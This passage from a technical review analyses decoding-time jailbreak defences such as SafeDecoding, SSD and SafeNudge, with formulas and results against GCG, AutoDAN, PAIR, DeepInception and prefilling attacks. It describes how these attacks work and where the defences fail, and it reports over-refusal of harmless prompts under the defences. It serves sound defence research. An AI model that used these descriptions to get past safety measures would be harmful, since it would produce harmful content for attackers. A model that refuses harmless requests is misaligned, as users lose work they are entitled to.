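"I" now has the highest score, so greedy decoding outputs "I". Both models then receive the text with "I" added, and SafeDecoding repeats the procedure for the second token. If the original model gave "cannot" and "can" probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, and the expert gave them 0.75 and 0.01, their scores would be 1.45 and −0.37, and the answer would begin "I cannot". From the third token on, the original model generates the remaining tokens by itself with its usual decoding method.

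A score of −1.50 can't be a probability. SafeDecoding states only that the scores are normalised to add up to 1, which doesn't determine how negative scores are handled. Dividing by the total would give "Sure" a probability of about −1.56. Setting negative scores to zero would instead give "I" 57%, "Sorry" 41% and "As" 2%. Applying a softmax would give "I" 45% and "Sorry" 30%, but leave "Sure" and "Here" with a combined 13%.

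With greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used in their main tests, the choice makes no difference because "I" comes first either way. It would matter for sampling. They also tried top-p sampling and found that attacks succeeded somewhat more often as p increased, which they attribute to sampling harmful tokens that the method had pushed down. This shows that such tokens can keep some probability, but it fits either option, because a token that is less likely in the expert than in the original model still has a positive score if its probability in the expert is more than two-thirds of its probability in the original.

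### Why a surviving refusal token loses points

With $\alpha = 3$, the formula simplifies to:

$$\text{score}(x) = 3p'(x) - 2p(x)$$

The original model's probability has a negative weight in the score, so if the expert's probability stays the same, a refusal token scores lower the more probable it still is in the jailbroken model. For example, if a weaker jailbreak had left "Sorry" at 0.12 instead of 0.02, its score would fall from 1.01 to 0.81.

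This seems to contradict the idea behind the method, which was to amplify refusals already among the model's candidates. Whether the original model's probability for a token raises or lowers its score depends on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the formula is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, so any probability the original model still gives "Sorry" would raise that token's score. When $\alpha$ is above 1, tokens score higher the more their probability increases from the original model to the expert model, and a token that was already probable has less room to increase.

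The size of a refusal token's remaining probability also hardly affects its SafeDecoding score. Raising the probability of "Sorry" from 0.0001 to 0.01 would change MULI's log-odds substantially but the SafeDecoding score by only about 0.02.

The push towards refusal therefore comes from the expert. Xu and colleagues likewise say on a 2025 poster that SafeDecoding identifies harmful queries through the shift in token probabilities between the original and the fine-tuned model. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) similarly describes the method as a kind of model arithmetic. But on the poster, Xu and colleagues also repeat the claim that the surviving disclaimers indicate the model's awareness of attacks.

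Under this formula, a token that has a higher probability than another in the original model keeps its lead only if it also leads in the expert, by more than two-thirds of the original margin. In the example, "Sure" leads "I" by 0.86 in the original model, so it stays ahead only if it leads by more than 0.57 in the expert. If the expert gave "Sure" 0.70 and "I" 0.20, both models on their own would begin with "Sure", but SafeDecoding would begin with "I". This may be partly why the method resists some attacks better than the expert does alone.

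### What persistence does contribute

The survival of refusal tokens can still matter because a token gets a score only if it is on the shared list, and it can't get on that list unless the original model ranks it high enough. If a jailbreak had pushed "Sorry" down to rank 5,000, the two models would almost certainly share five other tokens well before that rank, and the expert's preference for "Sorry" would have no effect.

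*SafeThinker* (2026), which extends SafeDecoding, raises a related problem. When the two models disagree strongly about the opening tokens, as they tend to when an attack has forced the start of the answer, SafeDecoding has to go far down both lists to find enough shared tokens. *SafeThinker* argues that this may dilute the expert's refusal tokens or exclude them. Going further down only adds tokens to the shared list, so it can't remove "Sorry" once it is there, but the list may fill up with other tokens before "Sorry" enters it. Dilution is a problem only when the model samples.

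Some indirect evidence suggests that refusal tokens do go missing from the list of shared tokens. Xu and colleagues varied $c$, the required number of shared tokens, on Vicuna. The attack success rate fell as $c$ rose and stopped changing once $c$ was 7 or more, which is above their main setting of 5. A longer list is more likely to include refusal tokens, so this is what one would expect if five tokens were sometimes too few. The attack success rate also fell as $\alpha$ rose to 3 and as the number of steered tokens rose to two.

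The list might also explain why SafeDecoding doesn't refuse everything. The expert on its own often refuses harmless requests, and the formula should carry those refusals over to SafeDecoding, because a strong preference in the expert nearly always outweighs the original model. The list could prevent this. After a question about caring for a wooden table, "Sorry" may rank so low in the original model that it never enters the list. "I" might get in, since it opens many harmless answers, but SafeDecoding could then produce "I cannot" only if "cannot" were on the list for the second token.

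If this is how it works, the original model's ranking separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and SafeDecoding depends on that. This would be the 2024 paper's best support for the claim that refusal tokens carry information about harm. But the expert may instead begin harmless answers normally and go wrong only later, in which case the original model prevents the errors by taking over after two tokens. Xu and colleagues could have tested this by checking whether refusal tokens were on the shared list for the harmless requests that the expert refuses, but they don't report doing so.

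### Results in 2024

The tests used GCG, AutoDAN and four other kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the prompt until it works. DeepInception asks for a story in which the characters tell further stories, with the harmful instructions appearing in the innermost one. SAP30 is a set of semi-automatically written attack prompts, and "Template" is a set of 77 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. The table gives the attack success rate, measured by phrase search, with no defence and with SafeDecoding.

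| Prompts | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (AdvBench) | 8% → 0% | 80% → 18% | 28% → 2% | 90% → 66% |
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 90% → 8% | 98% → 18% | 96% → 24% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 82% → 0% | 98% → 10% | 98% → 40% |
| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 72% → 12% | 72% → 6% | 82% → 64% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 96% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 100% |
| SAP30 | 83% → 9% | 88% → 7% | 80% → 16% | 89% → 65% |
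| Template | 40% → 5% | 62% → 8% | 59% → 4% | 89% → 44% |

On Llama 2, no attack succeeded more than 32% of the time without a defense, and SafeDecoding reduced all six success rates to 4% or less.

The DeepInception result on Vicuna stood out at the time because the six other defences that Xu and colleagues compared with SafeDecoding all left the attack with a success rate of at least 88%. Those defences included a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly and a filter for text that looks like gibberish.

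SafeDecoding also did little harm to ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers to varied tasks from 1 to 10, Vicuna scored 6.70 without the defence and 6.63 with it, while Llama 2 fell from 6.38 to 6.07. On a second test, ratings for helpfulness and depth fell by about 4% to 5%, while ratings for clarity and factual accuracy rose slightly on Vicuna. Generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2, because the expert runs for only two tokens. Other defences lowered answer quality more. On Llama 2, a method that puts an example refusal in the prompt stopped all six attacks completely, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.96.

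None of the attacks was optimised against SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks might get around it and suggest randomising $\alpha$ and the number of steered tokens to make that harder.

### Dolphin and Falcon

Dolphin was much harder to protect. With the defence, DeepInception still succeeded every time, and GPT-4's average harmfulness rating for the answers rose from 3.04 to 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5. At least two, and possibly all three, of Dolphin's largest improvements on specific attacks are less certain than they look, because the defended figures for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR come from prompts written for Llama 2, and the paper doesn't mark the undefended figures in the same way.

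One explanation is that a model without refusal training has no refusal tokens near the top of its rankings for SafeDecoding to raise. But a model can refuse few harmful requests and still be easy to protect with SafeDecoding. Falcon complied with 80% of plain harmful requests, nearly as many as Dolphin, yet SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's success rate on it from 96% to 0% and AutoDAN's from 82% to 0%.

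The difference could instead come from the experts. Dolphin's expert was trained on refusals that Dolphin had produced only because a system prompt told it to, and those refusals may not have taught the expert much. Xu and colleagues don't report how Dolphin's expert performs alone, so it's unclear from the results whether the weak point was the expert or the shared list.

### The expert model alone

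For Vicuna, they did test the expert alone. The figures in brackets are GPT-4's average harm ratings.

| Test | No defence | Expert alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% (4.70) | 8% (1.16) | 4% (1.12) |
| AutoDAN | 88% (4.92) | 8% (1.08) | 0% (1.08) |
| PAIR | 88% (4.66) | 18% (1.34) | 4% (1.22) |
| DeepInception | 100% (3.62) | 0% (1.04) | 0% (1.08) |
| MT-Bench score | 6.70 | 3.46 | 6.63 |

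Xu and colleagues' harm ratings suggest only a small gap between the fine-tuned expert and SafeDecoding, although they conclude that fine-tuning is not enough to stop jailbreaks. AutoDAN succeeded in four of 50 attempts against the expert and none against SafeDecoding, yet the average ratings were the same. Under DeepInception, the expert did very slightly better. The expert therefore already provided most of the protection after less than a minute of training, and the main benefit of SafeDecoding was keeping the model useful.

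The expert can come from a different model than the one it protects. Xu and colleagues trained a single expert, based on Vicuna, on data collected from several models, and used it to protect Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. It did about as well as each model's own expert. On Guanaco, for example, the GCG success rate was 20% with the shared expert and 18% with Guanaco's own, and the PAIR success rate was 8% and 6%. Because the change in probability that marks a request as harmful can come from a different model, it is poor evidence about what the protected model recognises.

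The expert was fine-tuned only on refusals of plainly worded requests, but it also refused most requests disguised by GCG, AutoDAN or a nested story. Its MT-Bench score suggests that it had learned to refuse many requests of all kinds. Alternatively, the network may have already connected the disguised requests with the plain ones, so that a few examples were enough to teach it to refuse both. Testing the expert on harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers would show which explanation is right.

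Xu and colleagues also had the expert classify prompts as jailbreaks or not, instead of answering them. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded 98% of the time against this defence, so the classifier flagged almost none of its prompts. The same expert refused all of them when asked to answer. AutoDAN succeeded 70% of the time against the classifier and 8% of the time when the expert answered.

A refusal habit that certain prompts trigger without any judgement about harm would produce this pattern, and so would a model that had become bad at following instructions. Llama 2's expert often ignored the request to classify and answered the prompt instead. The classifier also did well against PAIR, letting through only 8%, fewer than the expert did when answering. The experiment gives reason to doubt that refusal and harm judgement go together in the expert, but it can't separate them properly.

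### A defence scored by the phrases it produces

The phrase search that produced these success rates especially favors SafeDecoding, because the two tokens SafeDecoding steers can alone complete a phrase on the list, such as "I cannot" or "As an".

The harm ratings are a useful check because they don't depend on particular phrases, and for Vicuna they support the main result. The average rating for GCG was 1.12 over 50 answers, so at most one answer could have received the top rating of 5.

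For Guanaco under DeepInception, the phrase search and the harm ratings disagree. The phrase search counted 2% of attacks as successful, but the average harm rating was 2.54. Ratings run from 1 (no harm) to 5, so at least 38% of the answers must have been rated above 1. SafeDecoding did reduce the average rating from 4.34, but by much less than it reduced the success rate, which fell from 100% to 2%. The template attacks on Guanaco show a similar mismatch, with a success rate of 4% and an average rating of 1.82.

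The phrase search can also overcount successful attacks. With SafeDecoding, Dolphin had a success rate of 66% on plain AdvBench requests, but an average harm rating of only 1.84. If all of those successes had been seriously harmful answers, the average would have been well above 3. Many of them must have been evasive or useless answers that contained no phrase from the list, so the search probably made the defence look worse than it was for Dolphin.

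### Refusing and then complying

Xu and colleagues found that in 31 of 250 responses (12.4%), the model first rejected the harmful request and then complied. They call these cases rare. They don't state which models and attacks the 250 responses came from, so readers can't use the figure to correct the success rates in the table. If the phrase search counted all 31 as refusals, the attack success rate for those 250 responses was about 12 percentage points too low.

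In the published example, Guanaco responded to a DeepInception prompt about an assassination with a refusal that had little to do with harm. The model apologised and said it could not write science fiction with more than five characters because it was only an AI assistant. It then gave a general overview of how the characters might discuss the weapon's design.

SafeDecoding chose only the first two tokens. If these were "I" and "am", as the text suggests, the original model wrote everything from "sorry" onwards. Having begun an apology, it had to give a reason, and it cited the number of characters. In this case, raising the refusal tokens produced only the wording of a refusal, with no sign that the model had identified what was wrong with the request.

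Other published answers suggest the opposite. One PAIR prompt asked Vicuna to play the hero of a video game and write a tutorial on breaking into government databases. With SafeDecoding, the answer began "As an AI language model". Vicuna then wrote that it couldn't provide such a tutorial, and that hacking into a computer system without authorisation was illegal. The expert model was no longer involved by that point. After only two tokens had changed, the original model identified the harmful part of the request and gave the right reason for refusing, even with the jailbreak still in its input.

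This is better evidence for harm recognition than the attack success rates, because it concerns the jailbroken model's own output. It shows that the model still had the information needed to explain the harm, but not that it was using this information when it would have complied. The text that follows "As an AI language model" is also one of the most heavily practised passages in safety training, so a model could fill in the prompt's topic and the word "illegal" without assessing anything. Vicuna's refusal included a similar stock phrase, saying that it was not capable of playing video games, which no one had asked it to do.

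As a simple control, researchers could force the same two opening tokens on a harmless request in the same wrapper, such as a video game character's tutorial on setting up a home network, and read the reason given in the output. If the output called home networks illegal, the opening words would be the source of that explanation. If it gave an unrelated reason, as Guanaco's did, or switched from refusing to the tutorial, the mention of illegality in the hacking case would be much more likely to reflect the content of the request.

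## Other decoding-time defences and how they fared in later tests

SafeDecoding can raise "Sorry" only if the original model ranks it high enough to reach the shared list. Other decoding-time defences steer the model towards a refusal using a second prompt, a smaller model, a classifier or inserted text. Some of them would work even if a jailbreak had pushed every refusal token thousands of places down the ranking, so their success is not evidence that refusal tokens still rank high after a jailbreak. SafeDecoding was also much weaker in later tests than its 2024 results suggest.

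### Contrasting two prompts on one model

ROSE runs the same model twice at each step, once with instructions to be safe and once with instructions that encourage the opposite. It favours tokens that the safe instructions make more probable. The general form of such a rule is:

$$\text{score}(x) = \ln p_{+}(x) - \lambda \ln p_{-}(x)$$

Here $p_{+}(x)$ is the token's probability under the safe instructions, $p_{-}(x)$ is its probability under the opposite ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast.

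In an invented example, a jailbroken model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 under the safe instructions and 0.99 under the other instructions, and gives "Sorry" 0.001 and 0.00001. With $\lambda = 1$, "Sorry" scores 4.6 and "Sure" scores −0.1, so the model refuses. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "Sorry" scores −1.2 and "Sure" still scores −0.1, so the model complies.

"Sorry" can therefore be chosen even from a very low probability, if the model still reacts to the safe instructions despite the jailbreak. Because the rule uses logarithms, a hundredfold difference counts the same for low-ranked tokens as for high-ranked ones. But a meaningless token can also gain. If its probability went from one in a billion to one in a million, it would score 6.9 with $\lambda = 1$ and beat "Sorry", so a strong contrast needs some limit on which tokens can be chosen.

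Self-CD also contrasts prompts, but to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. Reweighting can lower the probability of safety tokens as well as raise it, so it protects a model only if whoever runs the model wants it to.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested both methods against seven jailbreaks. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and on OKTest, a similar set of harmless prompts. The table gives the average defence success rate, with the average over-refusal rate in brackets.

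| Model | No defence | ROSE | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% (5.6%) | 79.9% (9.5%) | 55.0% (6.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% (5.0%) | 45.0% (3.0%) | 37.6% (4.0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% (13.7%) | 50.9% (18.3%) | 31.6% (14.8%) |

ROSE doubled Llama's defence success but barely helped Qwen, where it stopped none of the ReNeLLM prompts. In the SafeProbing tests, the original Qwen's warning signal was enough for 83.1% defence success against the same attack. The prompts came from different experiments, but the gap suggests that Qwen had usable information about the harm and that ROSE's contrasting instructions didn't turn that information into a refusal.

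Self-CD reduced over-refusal only on Qwen, by one percentage point. On Llama it raised defence success by 17 points, although it was meant to reduce refusals.

Dang and colleagues' own defence, TERM, compares how widely the model spreads its attention while answering with how widely it spread it over the prompt. When the spread stays unusually wide, TERM shrinks or reverses one layer's contribution to the model's internal activity, rather than changing the token scores directly. Dang and colleagues report average defence success of 97.0% on Llama, 98.4% on Qwen and 89.3% on Gemma, with lower over-refusal than with no defence. They leave stronger threats, including attacks that adapt to the defence, to future work.

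### A small model as the expert

SafeDecoding needs an expert as large as the model it protects. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (SSD) uses a much smaller one, a 1.1-billion-parameter version of TinyLlama fine-tuned to start refusing even after the first words of a harmful answer. The small model also speeds up generation, because it can draft several tokens that the large model checks in a single pass.

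SSD works as follows:

1. The expert drafts a few tokens.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities at the same positions.
3. SSD combines the two sets of probabilities with SafeDecoding's formula, then keeps or replaces each drafted token.
4. After every $b$ tokens, SSD measures how often the expert's drafts survived and uses the result to choose between a mode for usefulness and a mode for safety.

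The measure in the last step is the match ratio:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{n \in \text{bin } i} I(n)$$

$I(n)$ is 1 if the expert drafted token $n$ and SSD accepted it, and 0 otherwise. The ratio was lower for harmful requests than for school mathematics problems, especially early in the answer. The two sets of requests differed in topic, and the harmful requests also came with the start of a harmful answer.

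When the ratio is high, SSD samples from tokens that both models rank highly, as SafeDecoding does. If none of the large model's very top tokens is on that list, SSD uses the large model's own top tokens instead. When the ratio is low, it switches to every token that either model ranks in its top $c$:

$$\mathcal{U}_n = \mathcal{V}_n(c) \cup \mathcal{V}'_n(c)$$

According to the paper, the switch keeps safety tokens that a shared list would discard because the large model gives them a low probability. Suppose that, a few words into a harmful answer, the large model gives "First" a probability of 0.90 and ranks "Sorry" in 5,000th place, while the expert gives "First" 0.05 and "Sorry" 0.60. In the safety mode, with the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.8$ for Llama 2, "Sorry" scores 0.48 and "First" scores 0.22, so the refusal token ranks higher despite its low rank in the large model.

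Because $\alpha$ is below 1 here, a refusal token that survives gains a little, whereas in SafeDecoding it loses points. For Vicuna the paper sets $\alpha$ to 2, so surviving tokens lose points there too.

The main test was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. The table gives attack success rates with 20 prefilled tokens, as judged by a language model.

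| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference. It steers only two tokens, and its expert model was trained to refuse from the beginning of an answer, not to recover from a harmful one. The paper also fine-tuned Vicuna itself on the recovery examples, but it still complied with 26.7% of the requests, a higher rate than with SSD.

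SSD did slightly worse than SafeDecoding on Vicuna against GCG, PAIR and DeepInception. The paper suggests this is because Vicuna and TinyLlama differ too much in conversational style. A difference in style could also distort the match ratio, since the two models may choose different words even when both would answer or both would refuse.

### Scoring the candidate tokens

*Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) trains neural-network classifiers to assess the safety of the top candidate tokens before the model outputs one. It then shifts the choice towards safer tokens.

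Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, give a precise rule for a defence of this kind, which they call c-FUDGE and use as a comparison for their own method. A classifier $G$ estimates from the model's internal activity how likely the text is to be unsafe. At each step, c-FUDGE tries each of the top $k$ tokens and keeps only those that leave the estimate below a threshold $\tau$:

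$$\mathcal{V}'_t = \{v \in \mathcal{V}^{(k)}_t : G(y_{<t}, v) < \tau\}$$

It gives all other tokens a probability of zero and divides their share among the tokens that remain. If the classifier rejects every candidate, c-FUDGE picks the least unsafe one.

This design depends on the original model ranking some safe tokens among its top $k$. These don't have to be refusal tokens, since a harmless continuation would do. The original model supplies only the options, and the classifier judges whether they are harmful.

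Fonseca and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B begin its answers to 260 AdvBench requests with a phrase like "Sure, here is a". c-FUDGE reduced the share of unsafe answers from 55.4% to 45.4%. It also tripled the time per token, because its classifier had to check many candidates at every step. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model, rose from 5.4 to 20.2, so the answers became much less fluent.

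### Inserting a refusal or guiding text

A defence can write safety tokens directly into the answer, whatever their rank among the possible next tokens. In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi first check whether a prompt is unsafe. If it is, they insert one or two refusal tokens, as in "Sorry, I can't", before the model continues.

Their detector uses gradients, which show how each parameter would have to change to make a given answer more probable. It pairs the prompt with the answer "Sure", computes the gradient, and measures how closely it points in the same direction as the average gradient for ten known unsafe prompts. It then does the same with the answer "Sorry". The comparison uses only those groups of parameters in which unsafe prompts resemble one another much more than safe prompts resemble them. A prompt counts as unsafe only if both similarities are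 high enough:

$$s_{\text{Sure}} > t_{\text{Sure}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{Sorry}} > t_{\text{Sorry}}$$

Here $s$ is the average similarity for each answer and $t$ is its threshold. The method needs no training beyond 20 example prompts and adds about 15 milliseconds before the first token.

Chiniya and colleagues' defence inserts a refusal, which doesn't need to have survived in the model's next-token ranking, but its detector does use the way the model responds to "Sure" and "Sorry". They write that the insertion guarantees a safe first token whatever the sampling method. The guarantee doesn't extend past the inserted tokens, and models using SafeDecoding sometimes refused first and then complied. On AdvBench, the defence let through one of 520 requests, the same as SafeDecoding, but these were plain requests without a jailbreak, and ordinary greedy decoding let through only two or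 three.

SafeNudge, developed by Fonseca and colleagues, intervenes only after the answer becomes unsafe. It uses the same classifier as c-FUDGE but applies it only to text the model has already written. When the classifier's estimate exceeds the threshold, SafeNudge replaces the latest token with a hidden passage that begins "Sorry, I was going to generate an unsafe response" and says a safe answer will follow. It then repeats the last few visible words so that the text reads smoothly, and the model continues. SafeNudge does this at most once per answer.

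SafeNudge cut the share of unsafe answers from 55.4% to 25.0%, while c-FUDGE cut it to 45.4%. SafeNudge added about a third to the time per token. On an uncensored copy of the same model, it cut the share only from 82.7% to 72.3%. A missing "Sorry" can't explain the difference, because the hidden passage supplies the apology whether or not the model would have produced one. The uncensored model may be less inclined to write something safe after an apology. The classifier may also have missed more of the uncensored model's unsafe answers, but Fonseca and colleagues found that a high share of jailbroken answers exceeded the threshold over a wide range of settings.

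In SafeNudge's published example, the model was asked for a website that promotes conspiracy theories. Without the defence, it produced a site called "The Illuminated Truth". The answer included disclaimers that the site was fictional and the content was for entertainment only, but these did not change the content. With SafeNudge, which inserted a hidden passage in the middle of a sentence, the model instead described a site that debunks conspiracy theories.

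### The 2026 re-test of SafeDecoding

Zhao and colleagues compared SafeProbing with SafeDecoding on two models that weren't in the 2024 tests. They applied seven jailbreaks to all 520 AdvBench requests, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The table gives defence success rates, so higher is better.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | Qwen2.5-7B, SafeDecoding | Mistral-7B, no defence | Mistral-7B, SafeDecoding |
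|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 14.0% | 18.8% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| IFSJ | 93.8% | 67.5% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| PAIR | 49.0% | 59.8% | 32.9% | 39.0% |
| REDA | 7.1% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 10.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 20.4% | 19.8% | 0.8% | 14.6% |
| DRA | 5.6% | 17.3% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7% | 37.9% | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| Average of the seven | 31.0% | 32.7% | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| Plain requests | 99.6% | 99.0% | 44.4% | 63.3% |

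The Qwen average includes a large failure on IFSJ, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers. Qwen resisted IFSJ well by itself, but with SafeDecoding it produced a harmful answer about five times as often. Excluding IFSJ would raise the Qwen average from 20.5% to 26.9%, which is still a small gain.

Newer attacks explain only part of the difference from 2024, because the results also differed for AutoDAN, which was in both sets of tests. In 2024, SafeDecoding stopped AutoDAN completely on Vicuna and Falcon, but in the re-test AutoDAN still succeeded on more than 80% of requests with both Qwen and Mistral. AutoDAN optimises its prompts for a particular model, so the two sets of prompts may not have been equally strong.

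The change of scorer probably matters less than it seems, because in each set of tests two kinds of scorer agreed about whether the defence had a large effect. Phrase matching favours SafeDecoding, but GPT-4's harm ratings also showed the 2024 improvement on Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate some of Qwen's answers from 1 to 5. SafeDecoding lowered the average rating from 4.61 to 4.00 under AutoDAN-Turbo, from 4.89 to 4.49 under DRA and from 4.74 to 4.72 under ReNeLLM.

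The models and their experts are the more likely cause. Qwen and Mistral had no ready-made experts, so Zhao and colleagues trained them with SafeDecoding's published scripts and default settings. They don't report how the experts performed alone. Mistral's defence success on plain requests was only 63.3%, which suggests that its expert was weak, because training it to refuse such requests should have produced a much higher rate. Putting an example refusal in the prompt raised the rate to 100%. SafeDecoding trains each expert on the original model's own refusals, and Mistral refuses fewer than half of these requests, so its expert may have had too few refusals to learn from.

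Qwen refused nearly every plain request, so a shortage of refusals can't explain its result. The jailbreaks may have pushed refusal tokens off the shared list, or Qwen may have started to refuse and then complied. The paper includes neither the rankings nor the opening words of these answers, so the re-test can't show which happened.

Zhao and colleagues were testing SafeDecoding as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. But three other defences that try to make the model answer more safely also did poorly, with averages between 34.0% and 44.2% on Qwen. Defences that detect harm and return a fixed refusal did much better, including one that asks the model to evaluate its own answer (80.1%) and SafeProbing (95.1%).

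### Refusing harmless requests

The SSD paper measured over-refusal in Llama-2-7B on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. It counted refusals in two ways, with a judge model and by searching for phrases.

| Defence | Judge model | Phrase search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuning on recovery examples | 29.6% | 49.2% |
| SSD | 20.8% | 30.4% |

With SafeDecoding, the phrase search found 164 refusals and the judge found 71. At least 93 answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but, according to the judge, still answered the question. SafeDecoding may often have made the model open with "I cannot" or "As an AI" and then help anyway.

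Chiniya and colleagues also counted refusals by phrase matching, averaged over Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and their results for SafeDecoding look even worse. They report false-positive rates of 45.1% on XSTest and 62.9% on ToxicChat, but these seem to be shares of all prompts, including the harmful ones. The precision and recall in the same table imply that SafeDecoding refused about 203 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (81%) and about 3,200 of the 4,717 harmless ToxicChat messages (68%). By the same calculation, gradient-controlled decoding refused about 15 of the safe XSTest prompts (6%) and about 129 of the harmless ToxicChat messages (3%).

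Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed with SafeDecoding in 2024, which would be very unlikely if the model had really refused two-thirds of ordinary chat messages. Phrase matching probably explains part of the gap, as it did on XSTest, and differences between the expert models may explain the rest.

The effect on other tasks varied by model. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.6% to 15.5% in the SSD paper, but Llama-2-13B's fell only from 32.3% to 31.5%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen's score rose from 0.81 to 0.87 and Mistral's fell from 0.49 to 0.42. SSD lowered Vicuna's score less, to 22.4%, but lowered Llama-2-13B's more, to 26.5%, probably because a 1.1-billion-parameter model that is poor at mathematics influences every token.

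SafeNudge lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 0.61 to 0.55. This is a drop of six percentage points, or about a tenth of the original score, though Fonseca and colleagues describe it as only 5%.

### Larger models and models that reason

Few tests of decoding-time defences go beyond 13 billion parameters. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested RAIN on Qwen2.5-72B. RAIN makes the model evaluate its own unfinished text and rewind when the evaluation is bad. Like the candidate classifiers, it has to find an acceptable alternative among continuations the model could generate, but the protected model judges them itself.

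RAIN reduced the average attack success rate over nine test sets from 23.7% to 8.3%, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 1.1%. The success rate of one search-based attack fell from 83% to 0%, but that of a set of role-play prompts called DAN fell only from 42.8% to 39.7%. If the model treats a harmful role-play as harmless fiction, it may do the same when it evaluates its own answer.

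Yin and colleagues also show how much a defence can depend on its implementation. In their tests, SmoothLLM, which queries the model with several altered copies of the prompt, cut average attack success to 0.4% but refused 96.4% of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues' version of SmoothLLM stopped only 44.2% of jailbreak attempts on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The two studies used different models and attacks, but a gap this large makes it hard to judge a method by any single re-test.

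Defences may also help larger models less. Dang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Without a defence, the 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted 44.6% of jailbreak attempts and the 32-billion-parameter one resisted 80.0%. TERM raised these figures to 87.0% and 84.6%.

The Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer. When they do, a defence that steers the first tokens would act on the start of the reasoning, for example "Okay, the user wants", where "Sorry" may be improbable even for a plainly harmful request. Steering the first tokens of the final answer instead would fit the evidence that Qwen3's internal push towards refusal rises sharply at that point, but it might come too late for models whose first sentence of reasoning largely determines whether they refuse. Neither Dang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran SafeDecoding or ROSE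 on a Qwen3 model, so their results don't show which position would work better.

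## Where the safety tokens come from in training and inside the network

The success of decoding-time defences doesn't explain why "Sorry" ranks near the top after a jailbreak. The argument for harm recognition depends on that explanation, because it assumes that a representation of harm raises the safety tokens and is active while the model complies. Some researchers have compared chat models with their base models to find out what safety training changed. Others have searched the network for the signals that lead to a refusal, and altered them.

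### What training changes in the ranking

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter base and chat models. The chat model answered an instruction by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and recorded how high it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. They called the position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

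Across 1,000 instructions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic. Some open a polite answer ("Thank", "Hello"), some introduce a list ("Here") and some signal a contrast ("However"). The shifted tokens also included safety tokens such as "sorry", "cannot", "apolog" (the first part of "apologize") and "must point", as in "I must point out". The words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted.

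These lists show which tokens shift often, but not how far each one moves. "Sorry" would count as shifted whether the base model ranked it fourth or 4,000th after a harmful request. If the jailbroken chat model ranks it fifth, ordinary text prediction could account for that when the base rank was fourth, but something in the later training must have raised it when the base rank was 4,000th.

The gap between the models narrowed as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the token the chat model chose had an average rank below 5 in the base model, and towards the end of the answer the base model often gave it a probability close to 1. This is partly because the base model by then had a long stretch of the chat model's prose to imitate.

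Lin and colleagues also showed that a base model can pick up the style without further training. They gave it a system prompt and three example answers written in an assistant's style, each ending with a safety-related disclaimer. With this prompt, the model matched or beat some chat models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, in an evaluation of safety, helpfulness and accuracy. If three examples can produce an assistant's style, including its disclaimers, the disclaimers may be largely stylistic.

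*Nudging* (2024) repeated the token comparison with larger models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B. The base and chat versions disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain about the next token. The base model is probably uncertain at the start of an answer, where refusals normally appear, because many different texts can follow a bare request.

### A few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested language models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

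They then gave the base models these openings and let them continue. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the result harmful.

| Start of the answer | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 68.6% | 85.4% |
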